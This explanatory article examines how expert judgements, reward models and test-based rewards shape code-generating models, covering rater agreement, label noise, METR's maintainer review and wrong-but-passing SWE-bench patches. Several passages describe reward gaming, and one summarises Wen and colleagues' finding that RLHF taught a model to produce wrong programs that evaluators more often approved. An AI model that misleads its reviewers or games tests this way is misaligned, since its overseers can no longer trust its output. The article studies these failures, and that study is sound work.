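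GPT-4o wrote those explanations, but a security specialist's review comment could replace them. For Version A, the answer would start with the specialist's comment on the joined query, followed by the code of Version C. The comment would supply the explanation that a corrected program alone lacks. Only a test on new tasks can show whether the model then applies the reason to a different kind of query.

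Critiques can also train a model to give feedback. In *DPO-F+*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted repairs with useful explanations. They took 53 programs by novices, expanded them to 534 with automatic edits such as renaming variables, and had three language models write feedback and a repaired program for each. A piece of feedback became the preferred half of a pair only if its repaired program ran, passed every unit test and averaged at least 4.0 on seven qualities, including clarity and whether a developer could act on it. This produced 6,284 pairs.

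Fang and colleagues also modified DPO. Standard DPO treats narrow and decisive wins the same, so they added a margin that reflects how much better the preferred feedback was. GPT-4 assigned the scores using criteria from earlier research, and people reviewed a random sample of 100, though the paper describes the result as alignment with developers' preferences. Another drawback is that, under the threshold, feedback that failed a test and feedback that was merely hard to follow both became rejected examples.

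### Scoring attempts during reinforcement learning

The methods described so far train the model on programs collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new attempts at every step, and each one needs a score. An expert can write a rubric for this, and a grader, usually an LLM judge, checks each attempt against the rubric's criteria and adds up the points.

Under the invented rubric for the invoice function, C scored 10 points, B 8, D 7 and A 6. The advantage formula from the reinforcement-learning example subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives advantages of about +1.52 for C, +0.17 for B, −0.51 for D and −1.18 for A. Because the expert made the safe query worth 4 points and the empty-list case 3, training discourages A, the injectable version, more than D, the one that crashes.

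Developers rarely want to reward quality on its own, since an empty program can look both tidy and safe. Kadam reports that all the reinforcement-learning methods in his review that avoided such code combined the quality score with a measure of correctness. A simple way to do this is to multiply the quality score by 1 if the tests pass and by 0 if they fail. Suppose a rater, or a model trained on raters' judgements, scores the four versions for quality as follows.

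| Version | Quality score | Tests | Advantage from tests alone | Quality × tests | Advantage from the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, injectable query | 0.2 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.2 | −0.59 |
| B, copied helper | 0.5 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.5 | +0.29 |
| C, safe and uses the helper | 0.9 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.9 | +1.47 |
| D, tidy but crashes | 0.8 | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.18 |

The products average 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Training on the product makes A less likely, although tests alone would reinforce A as strongly as C. Training on the product also reinforces C five times as strongly as B. D's tidiness does not raise its product.

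These advantages are relative to the model's other attempts in the same group, so training can reinforce insecure code. Suppose four attempts all pass the tests but are vulnerable to injection. Three score 0.2, and one scores 0.3 because its variable names are slightly better. The higher-scoring attempt has an advantage of +1.73, so training makes that vulnerable program more likely. Giving every insecure attempt a zero would prevent this, but then all four rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group. The model can learn to avoid the flaw only if it sometimes writes the safe version by itself, or if it has already learned how from fine-tuning on corrected code.

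Multiplying the functional and security scores causes a similar problem on hard tasks, where every attempt may fail a test and score zero. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) instead uses a weighted sum of the two and gives partial credit for code that parses, runs or prints something. Its evaluation was a small pilot in which the static analyser Bandit found no weaknesses, so it can't show what the security score contributed.

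When the scores are added, the result also depends heavily on their weights. If tests count for 0.2 and quality for 0.8, Version D scores 0.64 and Version B only 0.60. After normalisation D has an advantage of about +0.05 and B about −0.15, so training would slightly favour a tidy program that crashes over a working one with duplicated code. With equal weights, B correctly scores higher than D. Experts who score quality have no say in the weights unless the developers ask them.

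The advantage usually applies to every token of an attempt. Version A calls the existing helper correctly, but training discourages that call as much as the joined query. Over many groups the effect should even out, because the helper also appears in attempts that score well, but it takes more attempts to separate the helper call from the joined query.

Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, apply the idea behind masking to reinforcement learning. A second language model, the teacher, reads each attempt and identifies the tokens that make it safe. Each of these tokens earns a fixed bonus on top of the score from a reward model. If the teacher finds a weakness, it sets a penalty based on the number and severity of the problems, and the method divides that penalty equally among all the tokens.

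The penalty is therefore imprecise, unlike the bonus. A penalty of −1 on a 200-token program subtracts 0.005 from every token, including the harmless ones. Human reviewers' comments would locate a fault more exactly, because reviewers already attach them to particular lines of a pull request. Quan and colleagues used no human reviewers for this step, probably because there were too many attempts for people to review.

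### Why experts can't score every attempt

The following illustrative calculation assumes one million attempts, rounded up from the roughly 819,000 produced in SWE-RL, the reinforcement-learning run described earlier. It also assumes that an expert spends ten minutes judging each attempt, which is quick for code that belongs to a larger project.

1,000,000 attempts × 10 minutes = 10,000,000 minutes ≈ 167,000 hours

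One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years to judge every attempt in a single training run once. At $100 an hour, that would cost $16.7 million. At the pace of the SWE-Cycle annotators, who averaged an hour per task, it would cost six times as much.

Spending more money wouldn't remove the delay. The model can't begin its next step until the scores for the current one arrive, because its next attempts come from the updated weights. In SWE-RL, the model made 512 attempts per step. A hundred experts working in parallel would take about 51 minutes to score them, and 1,600 steps would take 57 days with experts working in shifts around the clock. The developers couldn't reuse the scores in the next run either, because the model would write different programs.

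Training a reward model takes less expert time than having experts rate every attempt. NVIDIA's preference dataset contains 8,857 comparisons of code, each with at least three raters. If each rating also took ten minutes, they would take at least about 4,400 hours in total, less than 3% of the time needed for the million attempts, and the resulting model could score attempts in any number of later runs. A rubric takes even less time when an expert writes one per task and a judge model applies it to every attempt. In both cases, though, the coding model learns from a machine's imitation of the expert. As the coding model improves, it produces code unlike any the experts saw, so developers need new expert judgements to check whether the imitation is still accurate.

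### What researchers and companies report

Published research on code quality seldom uses people's judgements in training. Kadam's October 2026 review classifies 628 studies by the source of their signal and the stage at which it was used. Six studies aimed at security used a human signal during training, as did one aimed at readability and maintainability and none aimed at efficiency. The review counts a study with two aims twice, so these seven entries may represent only six studies. Static analysers supplied a training signal in 23 security studies and 16 maintainability studies.

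The count of human signals, though small, may still overstate the role of expert raters, because a human signal can mean that someone selected the training examples, as He and Vechev did, rather than graded a model's code. A language model extracted the classifications and Kadam reviewed them. When a second person recoded a sample, the two agreed on 88.4% of the entries for stage, signal and target, so a count of one or six could easily be wrong. The review also excludes studies that measured only whether code worked, and it can't cover companies' unpublished work.

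In its 2024 technical report on Llama 3, Meta said that annotators compared two replies, marked how strongly they preferred one, and could then improve the better reply by editing it. Meta trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to select replies for fine-tuning. It then applied DPO with an extra fine-tuning term, partly to stop the probability of the preferred reply from falling. Llama 3 is a general-purpose model, and code was one of several subjects for which Meta collected human annotations.

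Codex-1 was the model behind OpenAI's Codex coding agent in 2025. OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning on real coding tasks had brought the model's code close to human style and to what people prefer in pull requests. It didn't explain whose preferences these were or how it had turned them into a reward. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wrote in 2025 that it had graded attempts by its SWE-1.5 model with tests, rubrics for code quality, and agents that try out the finished software. It didn't publish the rubrics or how much they counted relative to the tests.

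Those weights determine what a model learns from an attempt like Version A. Two companies could both truthfully report that they train on tests and expert rubrics, even if one company's training discourages the injectable query and the other's reinforces it.

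## How reliable expert judgements of code are

A model trained on expert judgements learns the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge. If two engineers disagree about a program, its label depends on which of them happened to read it, and even when they agree, both may be wrong. Researchers study disagreement by asking several people to rate the same code, and they study error by giving reviewers code with known flaws.

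### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two engineers each decide whether 100 programs are maintainable, with these invented results.

| | Second engineer: maintainable | Second engineer: not maintainable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer: maintainable | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First engineer: not maintainable | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 programs, but they would agree on many even if neither had looked at the code. Each calls 80% of the programs maintainable, so by chance alone both would say "maintainable" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "not maintainable" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), or 68% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

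kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) gives a widely used scale on which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. These terms are conventions, and "fair" agreement may be too low for training data.

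Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If each engineer had called half the programs maintainable and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.60. Real data show the same effect. In *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), two researchers sorted developers' comments on snapshot tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy. They agreed on 93.97% of the benefits and 92.34% of the challenges, but the kappas were 0.65 and 0.46. The effect was extreme in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), where annotators agreed 96.6% of the time on whether a bug report contained a summary, but kappa was close to zero because nearly every report had one.

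Raw agreement can also be misleading for security labels. If few programs in a batch are vulnerable, two reviewers who call almost everything safe will agree almost all the time, even if they never flag the same program. Kappa would be low in this case because it corrects for chance agreement. But it can't be used to tell which reviewer is right, and both can make the same mistake even when kappa is high.

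### Maintainability: experts see the same code differently

*Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020) draws on 1,976 ratings of code from nine projects. The raters were 70 professional software analysts, engineers and researchers from organisations including BMW, Facebook and Oracle. They rated their agreement with five statements on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The statements included that the code was easy to read, that it was complex and that it was maintainable overall. The final dataset covers 519 Java classes, each a single file with at least three valid ratings.

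Schnappinger and colleagues compared 2,872 pairs of ratings in which two experts had judged the same class. The experts gave different answers to at least one of the five questions in 73.4% of the pairs. Many of these differences were small, but in 17.2% they added up to more than five points, an average of over one point per question on a four-point scale.

In one case, two experts gave nearly opposite answers throughout. The file mixed simple and complex functions and had uninformative variable names but good documentation, so either expert could have defended their ratings. In 24 other cases, experts rated the specific qualities identically but disagreed about overall maintainability, so they must have weighed those qualities differently or considered something not on the form.

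Large disagreements were less common within one company, where they occurred in 9.9% of pairs. Schnappinger and colleagues suggest that personal preference or familiarity with a type of software might explain the disagreements, but they had too few ratings per file to separate the two.

Shared habits may also raise agreement between raters. In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) asked ten Java developers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, to rate 30 short programs written by ChatGPT. The developers had all worked on the same codebase. Their intraclass correlation for readability was 0.78, meaning that roughly 78% of the variation in scores came from the programs rather than from the raters. Agreement was lower on naming (0.67) and on whether the code used familiar patterns (0.53).

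The same researchers had earlier given those 30 programs to developers from different companies and found little consensus. They think shared conventions explain the higher agreement in the later study, though they note that the earlier one had missing ratings and used a different statistic. The reliability of a single developer's scores also depends on whether 0.78 describes one person's scores or the average of ten people's. The average is much more reliable, so if 0.78 applies to it, the standard conversion gives only about 0.26 for a single developer.

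Groups of students also agree with each other more than individual students do. For Buse and Weimer's *Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (2010), 120 computer science students scored 100 fragments of Java, averaging 7.7 lines, from 1 to 5. The average kappa between a student's scores and the group's most common scores was 0.18, but kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. The students agreed more on order. The average rank correlation between a student's scores and the group average was 0.55, where 1 would mean the same order. Shape of Code's *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students* (2012), a blog post that reanalysed the data, found very little agreement between individual pairs of students but good agreement between rankings combined by year of study.

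Some of this disagreement comes from individual developers being inconsistent rather than from differences in taste. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) examined existing datasets and found that up to a third of the developers' readability evaluations were self-contradictory. A reward model can't learn a stable preference from a developer whose evaluations contradict each other.

Raters agree more when a question has a factual answer. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* reports an average kappa of 0.691 between pairs of raters who judged whether automatically generated bug fixes were correct. That study used different people, code and answer choices from the readability studies, so the question alone doesn't explain the difference in agreement.

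*Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) reports that the average expert in Schnappinger's data had an F1-score of 0.88 when judged against the consensus on which files were maintainable. F1 combines two shares: how many of the files someone called maintainable really were, and how many of the maintainable files they identified. The score is less impressive than it sounds because 78% of the files were maintainable, so a rater who approved every file without reading it would also have scored 0.88.

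A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), gives a better idea of the experts' skill. It is the chance that a rater places a random maintainable file above a random unmaintainable one. The average expert scored 0.83, while guessing would score 0.5. So one expert's rating helps predict what the group would conclude, even though two experts will often differ.

The raters in these studies saw files or fragments in isolation. Schnappinger and colleagues left out duplication between files because showing the surrounding project would have taken too long. Their experts could not have noticed that Version B of the invoice function copies an existing helper. Reviewers who see the whole project can still disagree. Maintainers who reviewed patches that had already been merged accepted only 68% of them.

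### Security: reviewers overlook the same flaws

The more common problem with security is that nobody raises it. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, of whom 105 worked on security-sensitive software and 84% had at least three years of professional experience. When asked what they focused on during code review, only nine mentioned security. When asked specifically about security, 111 said they always considered it. Some may have given the answer they thought was expected, and others may have taken security for granted at first. Either way, a general question about code quality is a poor way to collect security judgements.

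Developers who miss a flaw in how a program checks its input can often find it after being warned that the code contains one, but many still can't. How often they review code also affects their chances of finding it. A separate security question on a grading form is a weaker prompt than such a warning because it doesn't tell the rater that the code has a flaw.

Researchers need code with known vulnerabilities to count what reviewers miss. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues planted vulnerable code in Anchor CMS, a program for running websites, and asked developers to find it. A research paper republished by HackerNoon discusses this experiment alongside studies of real review comments and concludes that developers can recognise certain problems, such as cross-site scripting, but that code review is relatively ineffective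 at identifying security issues.

Years of experience are a weak predictor of who will find a flaw. Schnappinger and colleagues didn't weight raters by seniority, partly because their industry partners had told them that long experience doesn't necessarily make someone more reliable. They were studying maintainability, but the objection is stronger for security, because a developer can work on billing software for a decade without ever attacking a login page. A more direct test is to give raters code with planted flaws of the kind they will have to judge.

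Kadam cites a user study by Perry and colleagues in which people using an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code but more often thought it was safe. The participants were writing code rather than reviewing it, but a rater who trusts fluent code would make the same kind of mistake.

### What more raters add

Suppose each rater picks the better of two programs 70% of the time, and the raters make their mistakes independently. The majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

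0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The same calculation for five raters gives 84%. The second and third raters together add about eight percentage points, and the next two add about five.

Real raters share training and habits, so they often make the same mistakes. Suppose a fifth of the pairs depend on something none of the raters knows, such as how SQL injection works, and they all choose wrongly on those. If each rater independently gets 87.5% of the other pairs right, a single rater is still right on 70% of all pairs, but taking a vote helps less than it would if all their mistakes were independent.

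| Number of raters | Independent mistakes | One pair in five beyond everyone | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 70% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 80% | 70% |

With three raters, accuracy in the second case is almost as high as in the first. By five the difference is clear, and adding more raters with the same gap in their knowledge will never take accuracy past 80%. Adding a security specialist could, provided the rule for combining votes lets the specialist's opinion count.

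Taking a majority vote among reviewers often doesn't make their security judgements more reliable. Suppose each of three reviewers has an independent 40% chance of noticing an injection vulnerability. At least two of them will notice it only 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one reviewer. At least one will notice it 78% of the time, but acting on a single objection also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer independently objects to 5% of safe programs, 14% of safe programs will receive at least one objection. Developers could filter out many of these false alarms by asking the objector to show an input that exploits the flaw.

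Another approach is to give better raters more weight. Wong and Tan (2025), in *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, have several annotators mark each line of a program as correct or wrong. They assume the annotators make independent mistakes, and weight each vote by the annotator's accuracy p:

weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right 50% of the time gets zero. If the 90% annotator calls a line wrong and two 60% annotators call it correct, the formula gives an 80% chance that the line is wrong.

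Wong and Tan estimate each annotator's accuracy by including problems whose answers they already know. Those problems have to test the right skill, because otherwise an annotator who is excellent at spotting arithmetic errors could earn a high weight and outvote a security specialist about an injection vulnerability. Their reward is the share of a program's lines that the vote judges correct, so a ten-line function with one line vulnerable to injection would still score 0.9.

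Maintainability has no known correct answers, so Schnappinger and colleagues used an algorithm that estimates each rater's error rates and the most probable labels together. The algorithm can reduce the influence of a careless rater, who disagrees with everyone else at random. But it might also reduce the influence of a specialist who keeps seeing problems that everyone else misses, because the specialist disagrees with the group too.

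### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Because a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula matches its predictions to the proportion of labels on each side, mistaken labels shrink the gap between its scores. Suppose every careful expert would prefer C to A, but 30% of the labels have been flipped by mistake. The loss is then lowest when the model predicts a 70% preference for C, which corresponds to a score difference of:

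ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85

With 30% of the labels flipped, the difference in reward would settle at 0.85 even for a perfect reward model with unlimited data, whereas with correct labels it could grow without limit. The model would also give the same difference to a pair on which experts really do split 70 to 30.

The limit affects strong preferences more than weak ones.

| Careful experts who prefer the better program | Score difference with correct labels | Score difference with 30% flipped |
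|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.83 |

If the 70% row is a minor naming issue and the 99% row is an injection vulnerability, a reward model trained on correct labels weights the vulnerability 5.4 times as heavily as the naming issue. With flipped labels, the ratio falls to 2.6. A reward model can therefore still learn from noisy labels which fault is worse, but its scores lose much of the difference in severity.

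Shrinking every difference by the same factor would do little harm, because the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation, but that division doesn't remove uneven shrinking. Shrinking also matters when developers add the scores to a test-based reward, which doesn't shrink. Taking the majority vote of five independent raters, each right 70% of the time, would raise the limit from 0.85 to about 1.64.

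All of this assumes that raters' mistakes are random. When most raters overlook the same injection vulnerability, as in the earlier example of five engineers, the reward model learns the wrong ranking, and more labels from the same kind of rater would reinforce the error.

### Training against raters' mistakes

Reviewers' error rates can rise during training even if the reviewers themselves don't change. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 40 are safe and 60 are vulnerable. Reviewers recognise the flaw in 40 of the vulnerable programs and approve everything else, so they miss a third of the vulnerable ones. If training then removes every kind of program the reviewers reject and leaves the rest in the same proportions, two-thirds of the new programs will be safe, up from 40%. But the reviewers will approve all the new programs, so the share of vulnerable programs they miss will rise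 from a third to 100%.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect with human participants in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward that imitates people's judgements. For their programming experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on correct solutions to competition-style problems, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

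Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they rewarded the coding model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study usually checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different evaluators. The full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, had a correlation of 0.49 with the verdicts.

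Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs that the model had written for 250 problems before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program, could run their own tests and earned more for correct, confident answers. They didn't know which version of the model had written each program.

| Evaluators' mistakes | Before reinforcement learning | After |
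|---|---|---|
| All verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that they approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The second row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Overall, the evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the trained model's programs, although correctness barely improved. They spent slightly longer on those programs, 558 seconds against 540, so they hadn't become careless. Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes after the model's training. The p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, which is weak evidence from so few people.

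Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model that they rewarded only when its program passed every test. On a sample of 160 problems, its programs became more correct, and the evaluators' rate of approving wrong programs rose much less. So the inaccurate reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused most of the harm.

The experiment differs considerably from expert review of production code. The evaluators were students, and the model was small. Training used two simple tests in place of human ratings, and the experiment measured only correctness. Professionals with more time might make fewer mistakes, but a larger codebase or a stronger model would make their job harder. Still, the result gives developers a reason not to rely on rising approval from the same raters as evidence of progress. They could have separate reviewers check a sample without a time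 limit, or plant flaws to see whether the original raters still catch them.

### Length bias

People often prefer longer answers, and a reward model can learn to reward length for its own sake. Kadam quotes Singhal and colleagues, who found that reward gains in RLHF came largely from longer responses. They didn't study code quality, so it's unclear how strongly experienced engineers favour long programs. Test-based training can also increase length. Kadam cites a study that traced longer responses, especially incorrect ones, to a bias in a common reinforcement-learning method. So we can't conclude from a model's wordiness that its raters liked long code.

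One remedy is to tell the raters what to do, as NVIDIA did when it asked them to prefer the shorter of two tied replies. Another is to add length to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(C preferred to A) = σ( quality of C − quality of A + γ × (length of C − length of A) )

σ is the curve that turns a score difference into a probability, and training estimates γ along with the quality scores. Suppose two programs are equally good but one is 20 lines longer, and raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. Without the length term, the reward model would score the longer program 0.41 higher. With it, a γ of about 0.02 per line accounts for the preference, and the quality scores can stay equal. The developers leave out the length term when they score new programs.

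The calculation can separate length from quality only if the data includes enough pairs in which the shorter program is better. Developers can collect such pairs on purpose, or they can pad a program with useless comments and check whether its score goes up.

A flat penalty for every extra line is simpler but riskier. It would correctly lower the score of Version B for its 40 copied lines, but it would also lower the score of a program that uses five extra lines to check whether the user has permission to see the invoices. If the penalty were large enough, a model trained with it might learn to omit the check.

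### Raters who ask an AI

Some raters don't make the judgement themselves. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, cites a September report by the news site 404 Media that multiple contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Schwartz doesn't say whether any of them rated code, but the temptation is obvious there because a rater can paste a long program into a chatbot and get a plausible review in seconds.

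Wen and colleagues hired 20 people for the programming task in their experiment and kept ten after a training phase, removing those who submitted ChatGPT-style answers or judged carelessly. They also disabled copying on the rating page so that evaluators couldn't easily paste a program into ChatGPT.

When a rater secretly submits an AI model's verdict, it costs as much as an expert's but contains only what the model noticed. If five raters all consult the same model, their votes are closer to one opinion than to five, as in the last column of the voting table. Agreement statistics can make this look like an improvement, because the copied verdicts match. If the model overlooks the injection in Version A, all five raters will approve it, and kappa won't reveal the mistake.

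Raters may also use AI openly, and model developers sometimes supply AI critics to help them find faults. The developers then know where the help came from and can compare the raters' verdicts with and without it. To catch undisclosed use, they can include programs with known flaws that popular chatbots tend to miss, but they would have to keep replacing these programs because each new model will detect some of the flaws that earlier ones missed.

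## How test-based rewards compare with expert judgement

With a test-based reward, no person scores the attempts, so there are no raters to disagree, get careless or hand the job to a chatbot. But a fault lowers the reward only if whoever wrote the tests foresaw it. Whether expert judgement is worth paying for therefore depends on how often experts would reject code that passes the tests, and on how often the tests themselves are wrong.

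### How a repository task produces a reward

The usual method for building test-based rewards comes from SWE-bench, the benchmark OpenAI drew on to create SWE-bench Verified. Each task starts with a bug report from an open-source project and the pull request that fixed the bug. The benchmark's builders restore the project to just before the fix and keep the tests that came with the pull request. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two resulting sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on correctly repaired code. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the repair and catch damage to features that already worked.

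The model gets the bug report and the old code but can't see the tests. When it has finished, software runs both sets of tests on its patch, the changes it made. The patch scores 1 only if it passes every test, as in the simplest test-based reward.

Suppose the invoice function crashes for customers who have no invoices, as Version D does. A fail-to-pass test would call the function for such a customer and check that it returns an empty list. An attempt that returned an empty list for every customer would pass that test but fail the pass-to-pass tests that check ordinary customers' totals.

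Rewarding the share of tests passed would be worse than the all-or-nothing rule. If a task has one fail-to-pass test and 60 pass-to-pass tests, a patch that changes nothing passes 60 of the 61 and would earn 0.98. However, the all-or-nothing rule gives a nearly complete repair 0, the same as no repair.

This kind of reward suits reinforcement learning because the model's developers can compute it as often as they like. If testing one attempt takes a minute, 512 machines could score every attempt in about 27 hours for a training run as large as the one Wei and colleagues describe. A hundred experts would need 57 days, by the earlier calculation. The developers could also repeat the whole training run without paying anybody to read the new programs.

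The scores are also repeatable. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, ran two sets of tests three times on each of 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework, and each patch got the same result every time. They had replaced four patches during this check, three of them because of a bug in their own software. Some tests fail intermittently or because a machine has the wrong version of Python, so developers have to find and remove those tests.

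### Maintainers review patches that passed

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with expert judgement on the same code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two came from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest.

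The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The models ranged from the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (second half of 2025). METR's sample sizes add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far it had got towards being mergeable. They worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, so METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. Nobody had prompted the agents to write tests, so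 METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which made the review easier to pass than a real one.

METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They weren't far from accepting most of the others, since they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable. Experts evidently differ over the finishing touches, and METR needed to allow for this before it blamed the models for every rejection. It divided the models' acceptance rates by the human one:

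adjusted rate = share of the model's patches that maintainers accept ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted acceptance rate is therefore 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

After the adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points lower before it. These gaps imply that an average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, while maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise.

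The adjustment favours the models because dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, an observed rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. On the other hand, maintainers who recognised an old human patch may have accepted it more readily, which would make the baseline too high and the models look worse than they were.

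Maintainers sorted the patches they rejected into those that didn't properly fix the issue, those that broke other code, and those of poor quality, such as verbose patches or ones that ignored the project's standards. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

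The rejections over functionality matter because the tests are supposed to measure functionality. A model's developers might accept a reward that ignores style and plan to handle it separately, but they have more reason to worry about a reward of 1 for a patch that doesn't fix the bug.

METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid patches by having maintainers review the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues (3.7%). METR's main results therefore count every failed patch as one that maintainers would reject, and correcting for the 3.7% made little difference. With only 27 issues, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 18%.

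METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. This limits what the study can show about agents' usefulness at work, but it matters less for training, where a reward also scores each attempt as it stands. The study covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects and used only one program to run the agents. Maintainers' standards may also shift as more of the code they read comes from models.

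### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of METR's study with models from 2026, so it's unclear whether the gap has closed. METR's data are too imprecise to show whether it was widening or narrowing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

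The blog Entropic Thoughts went further, concluding from METR's acceptance rates that language models hadn't become better at programming in over a year. Of the simple trends its author fitted, a flat line predicted the rates best, with an error score of 0.0100 against 0.0129 for a gentle upward slope. Five models are far too few to support that conclusion. The author also mentions claims that newer models had improved again, but replies that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully.

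Coding models' test scores have risen. On the archived SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of Vals AI, a company that tests models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved at least 90% of the tasks at every difficulty level. Scores are lower on benchmarks that also grade quality. Snorkel AI (2026) reported that the same two models and Claude Fable 5 each produced a "tasteful" solution to 34.7% of the tasks in its Senior SWE-Bench. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around maintainers' merge criteria. The top score on its hardest tasks was 13.4% at launch. Both benchmarks use different and probably harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to quality.

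Figures from everyday use look much better than METR's, even for models of the same period. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 pull requests that agents opened between May and July 2025. Projects merged about 81% of them, but in 78.9% of cases a single developer had read the agent's code, made any needed fixes and merged it. METR's maintainers judged the model's patch unchanged, while these merges often include a developer's fixes. Anyone using merges as a training signal would need to separate those fixes from the agent's code to avoid crediting the model for the developer's work.

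### Wrong code that passes

Some of the maintainers' complaints may reflect taste, so evidence of test errors that doesn't rely on maintainers is useful. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) rechecked the 877 passing patches that three agents had produced on SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench scores a patch by running only the test files that the original pull request changed. When researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench failed at least one test that the human fix passed. This figure excludes tests of coding conventions, such as checks for trailing spaces. In one case, an agent had changed how Django encodes session data in a way that the existing decoding routine couldn't read. A developer can catch these failures by running more tests, which takes more computing time.

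Next they looked for faults that none of the project's tests would catch. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the agent's patch and the human fix and prompts it to write tests that pass on one and fail on the other. It then runs each test 20 times on both versions and discards any with unstable results. PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the human fix.

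A difference isn't necessarily a mistake. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of these patches by hand, with the following results.

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
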